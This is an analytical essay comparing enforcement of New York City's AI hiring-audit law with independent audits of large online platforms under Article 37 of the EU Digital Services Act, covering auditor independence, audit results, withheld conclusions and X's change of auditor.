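In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the agency mishandled complaints and made mistakes when checking companies' compliance.

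The agency checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The agency had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed that it used AI nor posted an audit. Candidates are also least likely to complain in that situation, because they don't know that software has screened them.

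The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the agency promised to adopt most of them. It has since become more assertive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. These changes could help the agency catch employers with no audit, but they won't change what an auditor has to calculate or stop employers from deciding that their tools fall outside the law.

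### The EU's rules for platform auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has much stricter rules for auditors. Article 37 requires each online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to pay for an independent audit every year. In the first round, auditors had 178 obligations to consider, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. These range from having a contact point for users to assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Those risks include any that come from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and rank what each person sees.

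Article 37 sets three specific conditions for independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor must also have proven expertise in risk management and enough technical skill. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that this skill includes the ability to audit algorithms. These conditions are firmer than those in Part 4B of the accountants' code, but they still leave gaps. An auditor can sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice. A platform can also drop an auditor after a single year, so the ten-year limit does not protect an auditor who wants to keep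 a client.

For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. For any conclusion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The platform then publishes the report, although it can remove confidential information.

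Three of the Big Four, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round in 2024, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. The main exception was X, formerly Twitter, which hired FTI Consulting.

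The accountancy firms treat the audit as an assurance engagement, in some cases under ISAE 3000. For instance, the audit report that Google (2025) published on its Play app store begins with management's own determination for each obligation, followed by the accountants' assurance report.

### Results since 2024

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
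| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Other services | Wikipedia had no negative conclusions | Stripchat positive; Snapchat positive with comments; no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The figures come from Compact's *From regulation to reality* and *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, and from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG reports that 16 services, or 84%, received negative overall opinions in 2024, apparently because it counts two others as having no opinion. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had been subject to the rules since mid-2024 but had not published an audit report by December 2025.

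Auditors rarely give nearly all their clients a negative opinion, and the DSA's auditors deserve some credit for doing so. But failing one obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion, so that opinion hardly distinguishes a platform that sends some notices late from one that ignores serious dangers to children. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative.

KPMG, which audits platforms itself, describes the change between the two rounds as steady improvement. That may be right, but its three percentages add up to 100% in each year, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If auditors gave 11 negative conclusions out of 100 in one year, and the next year declined to conclude on five of those 11 with nothing else changing, the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% (6 out of 95), even though no platform had improved.

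*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted that some third-round reports had yet to appear on 1 December. In one that was already out, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that reasoning.

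The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), so OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor for it under Article 37 of the Act.

### What the auditors declined to conclude

In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of minors. KPMG did the same on six provisions for TikTok. In each case the European Commission was already investigating the platform. EY explained that it could not be sure of any conclusion because the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen.

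EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group that had advised auditors to refrain in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability, because a firm that passes a platform could face legal trouble if the Commission later finds a violation. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a provision for this reason, and notes that EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

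The auditors are partly right. Reasonable assurance that a platform complies is hard to give when a regulator may have proof that it doesn't, so the possibility of hidden evidence is a good reason to withhold a positive conclusion. But it is a poor reason to withhold a negative conclusion or to stop testing, because an auditor who finds a serious failure can report it without seeing the Commission's files.

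Auditors were similarly cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY said it did not offer "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY did check that the main factors in YouTube's recommender system matched the published description. This check is useful, but it can't show whether the system steers a depressed teenager towards videos about self-harm.

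This limit also applies to the most encouraging result of the second round, KPMG's report that negative conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% a year earlier. The provisions on these systems require a platform to explain in plain language how its recommendations work and to offer a version that doesn't use profiling. A platform can do both and still recommend harmful material. Even on these requirements, many platforms gave too little detail about how much weight each factor carries.

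The new results support one argument that technical testers make. According to KPMG, no platform's controls over its recommender system were good enough for an auditor to rely on alone, so auditors also had to check outcomes directly. At the retailer Zalando, the auditor did not find the controls sufficient for any obligation.

### Using the platform's own definitions

Much of the DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently", which somebody has to define before an auditor can test compliance. Holznagel found that in its audit of Facebook, EY usually copied the legal text as its criteria and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Under the contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user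 in the affected country for 24 hours.

The audits made these definitions public, which is valuable because outsiders might never have seen them otherwise. But the auditor accepted the definitions, so it checked Meta's compliance against Meta's own interpretation of the law. The White House accord has the same weakness.

When auditors interpret the law, they may disagree. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on a rule that lets users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, but the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently, and some tested compliance much more thoroughly than others. Someone comparing Instagram with TikTok therefore couldn't assume that both had met the same standard.

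Auditors reached firmer conclusions where the law was more precise. In the second round, 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to tell them how to challenge those decisions. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and in 18% of cases the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

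### How X replaced its auditor

Unlike the accountancy firms, FTI reached conclusions in 2024 about how X managed systemic risk even though the Commission was already investigating it, and some of those conclusions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risk. X claimed to have done a separate assessment of data risks but never provided it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering whether it might also create risk.

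X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the next round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG found that X then received no negative conclusions on any individual obligation, although the overall opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

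Albert argues that X could have expected BDO to withhold its opinion, because BDO belonged to the group that recommended doing so. But X may have had good reasons to change auditors, such as a lower price or a firm with more staff, and AliExpress also changed auditors in the same year. Whatever X's motive, the public lost an independent view on X's most disputed obligations, and Article 37 did not prevent this.

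The Commission can still act without an auditor's help. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its advertising records and misleading verification badges, and it has since fined AliExpress €550 million. It bases such decisions on its own legal findings. Albert asks whether the Commission still draws on FTI's negative findings in its investigation into X, and the Commission has not made this clear.

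### Comparing the two laws

| | New York City's hiring law | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications | No licence or required skills | Proven technical and risk expertise, but no authority approves auditors first |
| Criteria | A precise ratio with no pass mark | Broad legal duties, often with the platform's own definitions |
| Access | No special right to data; auditors reported difficulty getting it | A right to all relevant data, although X failed to produce one assessment |
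| Publication | A summary of results, if the employer decides the law applies | A full report with redactions, plus the platform's response |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation; one case found where the state found 17 | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but few decisions and slow investigations |

Neither law makes auditors go through the kind of official designation that notified bodies need.

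The main weaknesses of New York's audit system come from the law's design. Even if Big Four firms replaced every consultancy, employers could still decide that the law didn't cover them, and the audits would still use the median score. A better auditor might notice the ratio of 0.25 among people who wanted an interview and warn the employer, but the employer wouldn't have to tell anyone.

In the EU, the choice of provider seems to matter more. FTI and EY worked under the same law in the same year, and the Commission was investigating both of their clients. Only FTI reached conclusions on the disputed provisions, so the law did not prevent the others from reaching them. This is evidence against the view that licensed accountants are the most willing to report problems. It is weaker evidence that consultancies understand algorithms better, because FTI's criticisms were largely about missing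 procedures and documents. X may also have given FTI more to criticise.

The law's design matters in the EU too. Accountancy firms that hesitated over systemic risk were willing to fail platforms for sending incomplete or late notices. Clearer criteria would probably have led any type of provider to more definite conclusions, although platforms may also be worse at sending notices than at assessing risks.

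These explanations are hard to separate because each platform chose its own auditor and had only one a year. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025, with the same auditor. Wikipedia might have got worse, or the auditor might have become stricter. X changed auditors, but its systems and the period under audit also changed.

It is also unclear how much payment by the client affected the results under either law, because neither had a comparison group like the one in Gujarat. Accountancy firms did most of the platform audits and consultancies did much of the hiring work, so there is little evidence of how certification bodies or AI testing organisations would have done. The Commission could learn more by paying a different type of auditor to repeat a few of the platform audits with the same access.
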